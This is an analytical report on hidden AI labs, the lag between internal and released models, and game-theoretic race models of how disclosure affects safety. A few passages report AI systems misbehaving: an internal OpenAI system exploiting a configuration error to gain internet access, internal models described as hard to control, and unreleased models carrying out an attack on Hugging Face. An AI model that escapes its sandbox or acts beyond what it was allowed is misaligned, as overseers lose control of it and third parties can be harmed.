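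DeepSeek warned that its $5.576 million figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data, but many people took it to be the full cost of building a frontier model. The figure also treats the chips as rented and excludes salaries. V3 reused two design features that DeepSeek had already tested in V2, so the company had paid part of the development cost earlier. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips. That is far fewer than OpenAI has, but far more than the 2,048 used to train V3, and more than any small start-up has.

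On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. AI Frontiers quotes a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, which suggested that American intelligence had not looked closely enough to give a warning.

DeepSeek had already published evidence of its progress, however. V2's design had been public since May 2024, and the V3 report gave the cost and said that V3 had learned some of its reasoning from "the DeepSeek-R1 series of models", so anyone who read it in December knew that R1 existed. Investors and officials had not understood the papers, but a rival laboratory, Anthropic, had. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January that V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice a month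 earlier, as his company had.

DeepSeek is a poor precedent for a secret laboratory, since it published nearly everything and surprised people anyway. Publication did little to calm the reaction because the people who panicked had not read the papers. If someone in Washington had been reading them, the news would have come gradually over eight months, which would probably have caused less alarm than a sudden fall in the stock market on a single Monday.

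DeepSeek did not overtake anyone. Its R1 model came out four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, and Epoch AI thinks that rapid improvement in methods, perhaps with a lot of distillation, helps explain how DeepSeek caught up so quickly.

### The argument for a surprise lead

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a small group could overtake everyone else in AI. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence might depend on a few deep insights, and that a single project that found them could build a system able to improve itself too quickly for anyone else to react. Hanson expected capable systems to need a huge stock of knowledge and many modest improvements, which no project could produce alone. He doubted any project would get far ahead, because projects copy and trade with each other.

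In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether a state would notice such a project in time. He thought equipment would reveal little, because AI research can be done on ordinary computers and its theory needs only pen and paper. He was more hopeful about tracking people, because researchers able to make a fundamental breakthrough usually have a history of papers, conference talks or online discussions, and an intelligence service could list those researchers.

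The most developed recent version comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies how the brain bears on AI safety. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that large language models will not lead to superintelligence, but that a more brain-like method will. He thinks that once researchers understand this method, they may need very little further research and surprisingly little compute to get from unimpressive systems to superhuman ones. Outsiders who looked at such a project shortly before it succeeded would see a few people with an unfashionable idea and poor results.

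The human brain gives this argument some support. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. Twenty years at that speed comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than the small laboratory's 10^24. But the brain starts with what evolution built into it, and nobody knows how to write the software, so the comparison shows only that lack of compute does not rule out Byrnes's scenario.

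*Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that AI now does some of the work in AI research. As experiments become faster and cheaper, researchers have more reason to explore unfamiliar designs, which makes unexpected leaps more likely.

### What a small laboratory would have to beat

The main objection is that leaders benefit from better methods too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the access effect of greater efficiency, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from the performance effect, which lets every developer reach a higher level for the same spending. A developer with 500 times as much compute as a small rival keeps that advantage when both become ten times more efficient. The leaders have also increased their spending faster than anyone else, so the gap has tended to widen.

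To overtake rivals that have 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a small laboratory with 10^24 FLOP needs methods more than 500 times as efficient as theirs. At Epoch AI's best-guess rate, the entire field would take almost three years to make that much progress, and the laboratory would have to make it alone and in private.

The Transformer, probably the most important advance in language modelling of the past decade, gives an idea of how demanding this is. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, with the amounts of compute common in 2017, it was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM. A laboratory that had kept it secret could have matched a rival with 77 times its compute, but would have lost to one with 500 times as much. Google researchers invented the Transformer and published it, and OpenAI then built GPT on it.

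A small laboratory might also fail to recognise its own breakthrough, because an idea that matters enormously at large scale can look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, was only about eightfold in the smallest of the comparisons and grew as the models improved. The opposite happens too. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don’t look good at large scale". Telling these ideas apart takes large experiments, which a small laboratory may not be able to afford.

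*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple formula for the extreme case:

Capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until T also grows. If capability works this way, even a brilliant small laboratory is soon limited by its own computers. In the same work, another reading of the evidence is that the known algorithms may favour large scale because the field was scaling up and looked for methods that would suit. If so, a laboratory with few chips might find different algorithms by searching elsewhere.

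The objections about compute come from experience with language models, but Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from something else, so no measurement of Transformers can settle whether he is right. Progress has also been less even than a yearly rate implies. According to Gundlach and colleagues, two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale). This fits Yudkowsky's view that progress comes from a few insights better than Hanson's view that it comes from many small improvements. But both changes came into wide use through open publication, and both mainly helped developers with a lot of compute.

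Leaks make a private lead harder to keep. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues observed that leading developers had stopped publishing basic details, so efficiency improvements were spreading mostly through people changing jobs. This secrecy also slows followers. A very small group has fewer people who could leave and take its methods elsewhere, but its size also limits how much work it can do.

A small laboratory could matter a great deal without overtaking anyone in general ability in two situations. The first is when a task has a ceiling beyond which a better model brings no practical benefit. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and further investment has added almost nothing. If some form of cyberattack has a similar ceiling, a follower that reaches it is as dangerous as the leader. The second is when the laboratory builds a specialised model.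 AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, around a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help in developing weapons. A laboratory could train one with a few dozen chips, and anyone looking only for large training runs would miss it.

### Unpublished start-ups and borrowed models

If small, secretive groups could easily overtake the leading labs, Safe Superintelligence would be the obvious candidate among today's start-ups. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 to build superintelligence as its first product and release nothing before that. By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and had a staff of a few dozen, but it had released no model and published almost no research.

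Outsiders can hardly judge what the company has achieved. It never planned a product, so the lack of one isn't evidence either way. But its existence is public. Sutskever would have been on Bostrom's list, raising billions of dollars attracts journalists, and Google announced that it would supply the company with chips. The company also has a large budget for the calculation above. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the large training run in the example. A few dozen people with that much money could train a frontier-sized model on rented machines, and only the provider and the staff would know.

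Benchmark statistics would not reveal it either. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. Under realistic conditions it detected the doubling in two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. The method also needs test results, which a laboratory that releases nothing does not supply.

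Small groups have surprised people by building on other companies' models. In January 2026 a developer named Johan Land scored about 73 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning, when the best single model had scored about 54 per cent. His system combined answers from models that OpenAI and other large companies sold access to, and he had trained no frontier model himself. He overtook those companies on only one benchmark and for only a few weeks, until Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85 per cent. Anyone who works this way also depends on the leading companies, which can copy the technique, withdraw access, and spot an unusual customer in their records.

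Open-weight models remove that dependence, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them privately. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by about four months. Ho and colleagues found leading developers similarly close together in late 2025, when the ten best models were within 0.2 points of each other on a scale where the frontier rose 0.55 points a year. Both comparisons cover only released models, so the lag would be longer if a leader had a better unreleased model.

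For a hidden laboratory, the four-month figure matters more than any yearly rate in the table. Those rates apply to a group that trains its own model from scratch. A group that starts from an open-weight model gets most of its capability by downloading that model, and can use its thousand chips to improve it for its own purpose. This works only while some large developer keeps releasing its weights. As long as that continues, a government that wants to estimate the minimum capability of a competent hidden group should test the best open-weight model and assume the group already has it.

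## Estimating the gap between internal and released models

The leading companies run models that nobody else has access to, and the four-month lag between open-weight and closed models does not account for them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Almost every model spends some time in internal deployment before its release. A developer's hidden lead is the distance between its best internal system and what outsiders believe it has. To estimate this lead, outsiders have to estimate how long internal deployment lasts and how much the developer's models improve during that time.

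### Why developers keep models internal

Labs delay some releases for safety reasons. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates people's voices, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024, and used an early version for safety research in the meantime. Anthropic was worried about hacking with Claude Mythos, which the company described in the leaked drafts as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities, according to The Decoder. It planned to let a few customers evaluate the model for cybersecurity work first, then widen access gradually.

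Cost can also delay a release. In the drafts, Anthropic called Mythos very expensive to serve and said it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Chips used to serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time, so a company that is short of chips may prefer to wait for a more efficient version.

Developers also fear that a rival able to query a model could distil it or use it to speed up its own research. Stix and colleagues think that a company close to AGI might therefore stop releasing its best models and sharing information about them until it had won the race.

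A developer may get the most value from a very capable model by using it internally. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do part of their work could earn the developer more by improving its next model than by serving customers.

### How research use can widen the hidden lead

A leading developer can use its best internal model to build the next one, while developers without such a model have to use released models. Stix and colleagues expect this to create a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the companies furthest ahead are best able to extend their lead.

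Suppose an internal model lets its developer do in a year what would take 18 months with the best released model. A competitor that relies on released models then falls six months further behind every year. A competitor with a good internal model of its own falls behind much more slowly, because its disadvantage depends on the difference between the two internal models. So the effect should be weakest between OpenAI and Anthropic and strongest between either of them and a small laboratory.

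How fast this could go is uncertain. Stix and colleagues describe a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. But those artificial researchers would need chips both to run on and for their experiments, so the company would soon run into the same computing limits that hold back small laboratories.

The evidence from Mythos was modest. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the model's large improvements and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos had independently made a major research contribution, but the claims did not hold up when the company investigated. Anthropic could not publish the best evidence for its conclusion because the details would have revealed the research. The conclusion may also be out of date, because in November the company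 declared that its threshold for AI-assisted research had been met.

Those mistaken claims also show that a developer can misjudge its own model. Stix and colleagues suspect that companies test models less thoroughly before internal use than before release, and learn what a model can do largely by using it. If so, a company could not tell a rival government exactly how far it had got during the first weeks of internal use, even if it wanted to.

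### How long the public waited for Mythos

Claude Mythos is the best-documented recent case. Anthropic was still training it in February 2026. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem* reports that researchers threw away three days of training that month because they found unwanted behaviour. On 24 February, Anthropic gave its staff an early version. By 26 March, when Fortune reported a leak, the company had drafted an announcement that began "We have finished training a new AI model: Claude Mythos".

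Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, is dated 7 April. The public got a model of the same class on 9 June, the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic had a fully trained model of this class at least 75 days before the public did, from 26 March to 9 June. The true gap is longer, because Anthropic must have finished training before the leak. Counting from the first internal use, it is 105 days.

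These dates do not show how much better Anthropic's best model was than the public's at any given time. The model released in June was not the one in the leak, since Anthropic (2026) described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model. The company must have had that model before the public did, and by June it may already have been training a better one. Staff may also have had more capable versions of the released model than customers did. Developers often experiment with versions that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and Stix and colleagues note that such safeguards often make a model less capable.

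The time until a model's release also differs from the time until outsiders learn that it exists. The press reported a leak about Mythos on 26 March, about a month after Anthropic's staff began using the model. Without the leak, everyone except the company's staff and early customers would probably have learned of Mythos on 7 April. The leak reduced the hidden lead by making outsiders' beliefs more accurate, but it did not give the public earlier access to the model.

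Stix and colleagues collected some older cases. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT" in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Together with Mythos, these cases suggest a delay of three to six months is common for a major model, though the sample is small and probably biased. Outsiders learn the length of a delay only when it ends, so the sample omits models that are never released.

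### Calculating the observer's error

Suppose that capability, measured by time horizon, doubles every D months, and that outsiders see each level of capability L months after the developer reaches it. An outsider who takes the latest release for the frontier is then looking at the frontier of L months ago. Since then capability has doubled L ÷ D times, so the outsider underestimates it by a factor of

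2^(L ÷ D)

| Doubling time (D) | L = 3 months | L = 6 months | L = 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 23 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Assume that D is four months and L is six months. If the best released model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, or two days' work, the best internal model can complete tasks of about 45 hours, or more than a week's work. If L were instead three and a half months, the time between the first internal use of Mythos and the June release, the internal model's tasks would be about 1.8 times as long as the released model's.

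The doubling time, D, is very uncertain. METR's estimates range from about seven months for the whole period since 2019 to about three months for models since 2024. Other recent estimates are close to four months. METR also cannot tell whether the pace has changed since its tasks became too easy for the best models. A doubling time of two months is shorter than any of these estimates, but it is worth including because, if AI is speeding up research, progress inside the companies may be faster than the trend in released models implies.

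An outsider who knew both L and D could correct for the lag by multiplying. A changing lag is harder to deal with. Suppose a company's internal models keep doubling in time horizon every four months, but the company becomes more cautious and L grows from three months to nine over a year. Outsiders would see only six months of progress in that year, because the frontier they see would be three months old at the start and nine months old at the end. They would conclude that the doubling time had lengthened to eight months, although internal progress had not slowed.

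Outsiders can just as easily overestimate the pace of progress. If the lag between internal and released models shrinks from nine months to three over a year, they see 18 months of progress in 12 and think that the doubling time has fallen below three months. A rival government could mistake a company's release of its backlog for a sudden acceleration in research.

The formula also depends on how well task length measures capability. Being able to complete tasks 2.8 times as long does not make a model 2.8 times as useful or as dangerous. A modest increase could matter a great deal if it let a model carry out some form of cyberattack unaided, while a large one might change little.

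### What researchers expected

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked, or had worked, at a leading AI company, and nine were academics. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave more qualified answers, and some thought it would depend on the company.

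Researchers most often expected secrecy because a released model would help competitors, a reason they gave in 12 interviews. In ten interviews, they pointed to the shortage of computing power. One argued that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, and that few customers would pay that much for the same computing power. In six interviews, researchers raised the danger that a capability would spread to people who might misuse or copy it.

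The main argument against expecting secrecy was companies' need for money, which came up in ten interviews. One start-up founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assume, because companies have to raise billions every year and investors want to see revenue grow. In seven interviews, researchers expected the government to step in, and one thought the FBI would raid a company that kept such a model to itself. Others mentioned some companies' culture of openness, or the value of selling to customers who know far more about their own fields than an AI company does. Researchers in only three interviews doubted that a company could keep its advantage even if it tried.

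The sample is not representative. Field and colleagues found many participants through papers on self-improving AI or through other participants, which favored people with a strong interest in the subject. They used Claude to sort the transcripts into categories, and the figures of a half and a fifth come from that sorting. The abstract gives a different count, 17 of 25, for the looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such systems for internal use.

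A year later, neither side had been clearly right. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.2 but released Fable 5.2 to the public. One participant had expected something similar, with companies keeping their largest model to themselves and selling cheaper ones distilled from it.

### The Axios report

The strongest claim about the present gap comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the latest internal models could be released safely. They described these models as far more powerful than anything either company had released, and hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some wanted to keep future frontier models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

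Mills does not name her sources. They may know the models well, but people frightened by a model are more likely to talk to a reporter than people who find it disappointing. "Far more powerful" is also imprecise, since it could describe a time horizon twice as long or eight times as long.

The replies that Mills quotes do not settle the question, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied having much better models than the public could use. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

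Public evidence also shows that such models exist. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and OpenAI has published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Unreleased models also carried out the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. This evidence makes Mills's report more credible. But mathematical results are weak evidence of how good a model is at AI research, where it has to wait for experiments and cannot always check its own answers.

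OpenAI acknowledged on 18 November that it was holding back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Infobae. It had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Such a pause keeps the internal models' lead over released ones from growing, while delaying only releases lets it grow. Outsiders who see no new model cannot tell which has happened unless the company tells them.

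### What pushes models into the open

By late November neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced that it would stop releasing models, and competition gives both a strong reason to continue. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI researcher advertising GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that surpasses top human intelligence in some domains, for $20 a month. He also notes that the leading models tied on one general index unless users ran Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting. When products are that close, a company that withholds an improvement risks losing customers.

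But a company only needs to sell something as good as what its competitors sell. If it has two internal models that are better than its competitors' products, it can release the weaker one and keep the stronger without necessarily losing revenue. Competition therefore limits how far a company's products can fall behind those of its rivals, but it does much less to limit how far they can fall behind the company's own internal models. If both leading companies became more cautious at once, even that competitive pressure would ease.

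Boasting, leaks and job changes can inform outsiders even when a lab releases nothing. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was good publicity for Anthropic, but it also showed everyone else that the company had a better model. OpenAI has gone further and published internal pretraining figures, although its chief scientist, Pachocki, conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. However, companies choose what to boast about, and they rarely advertise what their models cannot do.

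When more than two dozen people are willing to leak a company's private debates, the company can hardly hide that it has a better model than the one it has released. It can still hide how much better the model is and how it works. Researchers who change employers can take some of that knowledge with them, but they usually take it to a rival laboratory, so the public learns little.

Governments may also learn more than the public does. By "internal models", Field and colleagues' participants generally meant models withheld from customers, not necessarily from the state. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three American government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most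 sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. The announcement showed that the American government had information from the companies that foreign governments might lack, but it did not reveal whether the discoveries came from unreleased models. It is unclear how far existing laws would oblige a company to disclose what an internal model can do.

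Nearly all these pressures are weaker for a small private laboratory. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has no product to keep competitive and few people who could leak information. Stix and colleagues think it very likely that the company will keep every system it builds on the way to superintelligence internal. The formula for the observer's error can't be used here because it starts from a released model, and there is none.

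## Working out whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

Economists and political scientists have used mathematical models to study whether a race becomes safer when companies and governments can see how far ahead a rival is. Their answers differ, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much luck affects who wins and whether competitors can react to what they learn.

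### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

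A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, meaning how much worse a team finds a rival's safe win than its own. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins safely, to 1, where it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, capability usually matters more than dropping precautions.

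Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. With no information, teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with public information everyone knows everyone's. In each condition, the researchers look for an equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

### Two bitter rivals

Take two teams with e = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

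With no information, both teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. Suppose both start at complete safety (s = 1) and one cuts s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/2, and because a safe win is worth 1, its expected payoff rises by the same amount. But the cut also adds a disaster risk of ε to the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain roughly equals the loss for a tiny cut, and the loss is greater for a larger one. Both teams therefore stay at s = 1, and the probability of disaster is 0.

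With private information, a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. Suppose a team expects its rival to set a safety level equal to half the rival's capability. A rival with capability y then scores y/2, so the team wins if y is less than 2(x − s). Since y can be anywhere from 0 to 2, the chance of that is x − s, and the team's expected payoff is

s × (x − s)

This is highest when s = x/2, so if each team expects the other to follow the rule, both will follow it. The more capable team always wins. Its capability is 4/3 on average, so its average safety level is 2/3 and the probability of disaster is 1/3.

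With public information, the teams' choices depend on the leader's lead in capability, D. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the laggard can overtake it only with a safety level below s − D. Overtaking is therefore worth slightly less than s − D to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard gives way as long as

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ D/e

So the leader chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. If it took any more precautions, the laggard would win by skipping them.

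At e = 1 the leader's safety level equals its lead. The probability of disaster is 1 − D when the lead is below 1, and zero when it is larger. For two capabilities between 0 and 2, the probability density of a lead D is 1 − D/2, so small leads are more common than large ones. The overall probability of disaster is

∫ (1 − D)(1 − D/2) dD, from D = 0 to 1, = 1 − 3/4 + 1/6 = 5/12

Armstrong's general formulas give the same three results: 0, 1/3 and 5/12. The race becomes more dangerous each time the teams learn more. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, because everyone would be better off not knowing.

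Public information is worse than private information here because it also leads two strong teams to take large risks if they are close in capability. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too.

The condition with no information is the safest, but it is no longer realistic. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Leading companies now test their models constantly, so the useful comparison is between private and public information.

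### How enmity and extra teams change the result

Armstrong's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for other values of e and µ and for larger numbers of teams.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (µ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
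| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When e is 0.5 and µ is 1, public information is safer than private. A trailing team that minds losing only half as much gives way more readily when it sees it is behind, so the leader can take more precautions. The leader's safety level is D/e, so halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles that level for the same lead, D. With private information, the same change raises a team's safety level only from x/2 to x/1.5.

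This matters for deciding who should see which information. Two American companies may mind losing to each other less than the American and Chinese governments would. If so, the same disclosure could make competition between the companies safer but competition between the governments more dangerous.

In the last two rows, adding teams increases the danger more than adding information does. With five teams, the race is so dangerous that it hardly matters whether they know each other's positions. But when information is private and skill matters far more than cutting corners, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win.

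### When luck helps to decide the winner

In Armstrong's model a team with the tiniest advantage in score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, think this is unrealistic because research involves luck. They keep the rest of the set-up for two states but give the weaker performer a chance:

Probability that i wins = exp(m × score of i) ÷ [exp(m × score of i) + exp(m × score of j)]

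The parameter m is decisiveness, or how reliably a small advantage in performance wins the race. A state that scores 0.1 higher than its rival wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

In the model, revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who discover that they are close cut corners to win. The danger from close rivals outweighs the benefit from distant ones only when decisiveness (m) is high. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, public information makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

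The reason is that luck most reduces the temptation to drop precautions where that temptation was strongest. When m is high and two states can see that they are level, dropping a few precautions almost guarantees victory. As m falls and luck matters more, dropping the same precautions improves each state's chances only slightly, so both quickly become more careful. With private information, a state doesn't know whether its rival is close, so it never had as strong a reason to drop a few precautions, and its behaviour changes less as m falls.

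The example doesn't show that public information keeps getting more dangerous as m rises. Armstrong's formulas cover the extreme case where the better performer always wins, and they give about 49 per cent in both conditions for the same enmity and capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a general condition under which public information is riskier in that extreme case. At e = 1 the condition requires µ to be above 3, which is too strict, because public information is already riskier in the worked example with µ = 2. Their formula has a cube where Armstrong's results lead to a square.

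How disclosure affects a laggard depends on how far behind it is. A laggard that doesn't know it is far behind a capable leader may take large risks that it would avoid if it knew. But if it is only slightly behind, it may not take such risks until it finds out.

### Laggards who gamble

The finding that distant rivals relax may not hold when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a race over time in which states decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. When rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford's team also found that a larger gap makes the race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when enmity is high. A highly hostile state that is behind has little to lose by taking risks with safety,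 because it regards defeat as a catastrophe.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a short, simplified race made more unsafe choices when they fell behind. However, players risked only their own payoffs, whereas an AI disaster would also harm rivals and everyone else. The experiment also did not test whether transparency or monitoring would change players' choices.

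So showing a hostile government that it is far behind could make it either give up or become desperate. The models' results are more consistent when rivals are less hostile, and in that case the one that is behind tends to hold back.

### When the loser can cause the disaster

In the models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster, but an AI company doesn't have to win the race to have a serious accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also let safety depend on both competitors:

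Overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

If γ is 1, only the winner's choices matter, and if γ is 0.5, both states' choices matter equally. As γ falls, the race becomes more dangerous in all three information conditions. Losers tend to be less capable and more reckless, so giving their choices more weight adds risk. Each state also has less reason to be careful, because it bears the full slowdown from its precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

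This second problem can be large. In the no-information condition, the states' safety level is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), unless it is already at its maximum. With e = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, safety falls to 55 per cent of what it would have been.

For AI, this means observers should also watch the labs that are behind. If a weaker lab's internal tests could cause serious harm, knowing its safety practices may be as useful as knowing how capable the leader is.

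### How decisive is the AI race?

Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that experts thought human-level AI was decades away. They warned against cutting corners because of exaggerated claims about rapid progress, and favoured public knowledge while decisiveness was low. That advice is harder to apply now because progress has been much faster than many of those experts expected.

A race is decisive if a small lead settles the outcome, and fast progress alone doesn't make that true. The small gaps that Ho and colleagues found between the leading models could mean either that the race is dangerously close or that small leads don't matter much. So far, companies that fell slightly behind have usually been able to catch up, which suggests that the commercial race isn't very decisive.

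Stix and colleagues expect that a company could use its best internal model to extend its lead, in which case a small advantage might become permanent. Publishing test results would probably make the race safer before companies can do this, but could make it more dangerous afterwards.

More recent models use the same ideas. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the frontrunner a probability of winning of 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−Δ/σ)] when both sides pause, where Δ is its advantage and σ is uncertainty about the technology. A high σ has the same effect as low decisiveness. If two governments disagree about σ, one may think a small lead is worthless while the other thinks it is worth a serious gamble, even if both know its exact size.

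### Hiding discoveries during a race

The Armstrong and Emery-Xu models treat knowledge as something competitors either have or lack. In a real race, competitors can also choose what to reveal along the way, and their rivals can change plans in response.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) for the finding that competitors who learn they are far behind may give up. By implication, laggards who don't know how far behind they are may keep racing for a prize they have little chance of winning. But secrecy can also keep competitors out, because just showing that something is possible can encourage others to try. News of a breakthrough that discourages an existing laggard may therefore attract new entrants.

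A leader may also have a selfish reason to let its rivals waste time. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to develop a product. Each can use an existing technology or look for a new one that would let it finish faster.

Suppose the product takes an average of 24 months with the old technology. Finding the new technology takes an average of 12 months, and finishing the product with it takes another four on average. At first, both firms should look for the new technology, because 16 months is less than 24. Once firm A has found it, firm B has a better chance of winning with the old one. In the model, a breakthrough can come at any moment with a constant probability, so firm B would have a 1 in 7 chance of beating A if it switched to the old technology and a 1 in 8 chance if it kept looking for the new one.

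If A keeps its discovery secret, B doesn't know that it should switch and keeps looking for something A already has. This raises A's chance of winning from 86 to 88 per cent. The advantage is small with these numbers, but A gives up nothing to get it.

Firm A could instead patent the technology and charge B to use it, which would speed up both firms. Kim and Poggi find that firms prefer secrecy when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects a firm that was using a technology before somebody else patented it. Otherwise they may share the technology for a fee. *Preemption Games with Private Information* concludes that stronger patents need not lead to more disclosure.

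The prize in AI is enormous and companies already keep their most valuable methods secret, so Kim and Poggi's reasoning suggests that they will go on concealing intermediate discoveries. Kim and Poggi regard the resulting slowdown in innovation as a loss. Their model leaves out accidents, however, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome the delay. But concealment slows down the laggard, so the leader's hidden lead can grow.

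Firms can also disclose what they know about the project itself, rather than their position in the race. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, model firms that each have some evidence about whether a risky project is worthwhile and compete to invest first. Rules that encourage all firms to disclose equally can backfire, especially when competition is severe. When the firms are identical and the winner takes everything, disclosure doesn't change overall welfare, because competition uses up all the gains. A rule requiring every AI company to publish the same information therefore may not make the race safer.

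### Seeing a rival in time to respond

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would do this out of self-interest. In their analysis, visibility helps.

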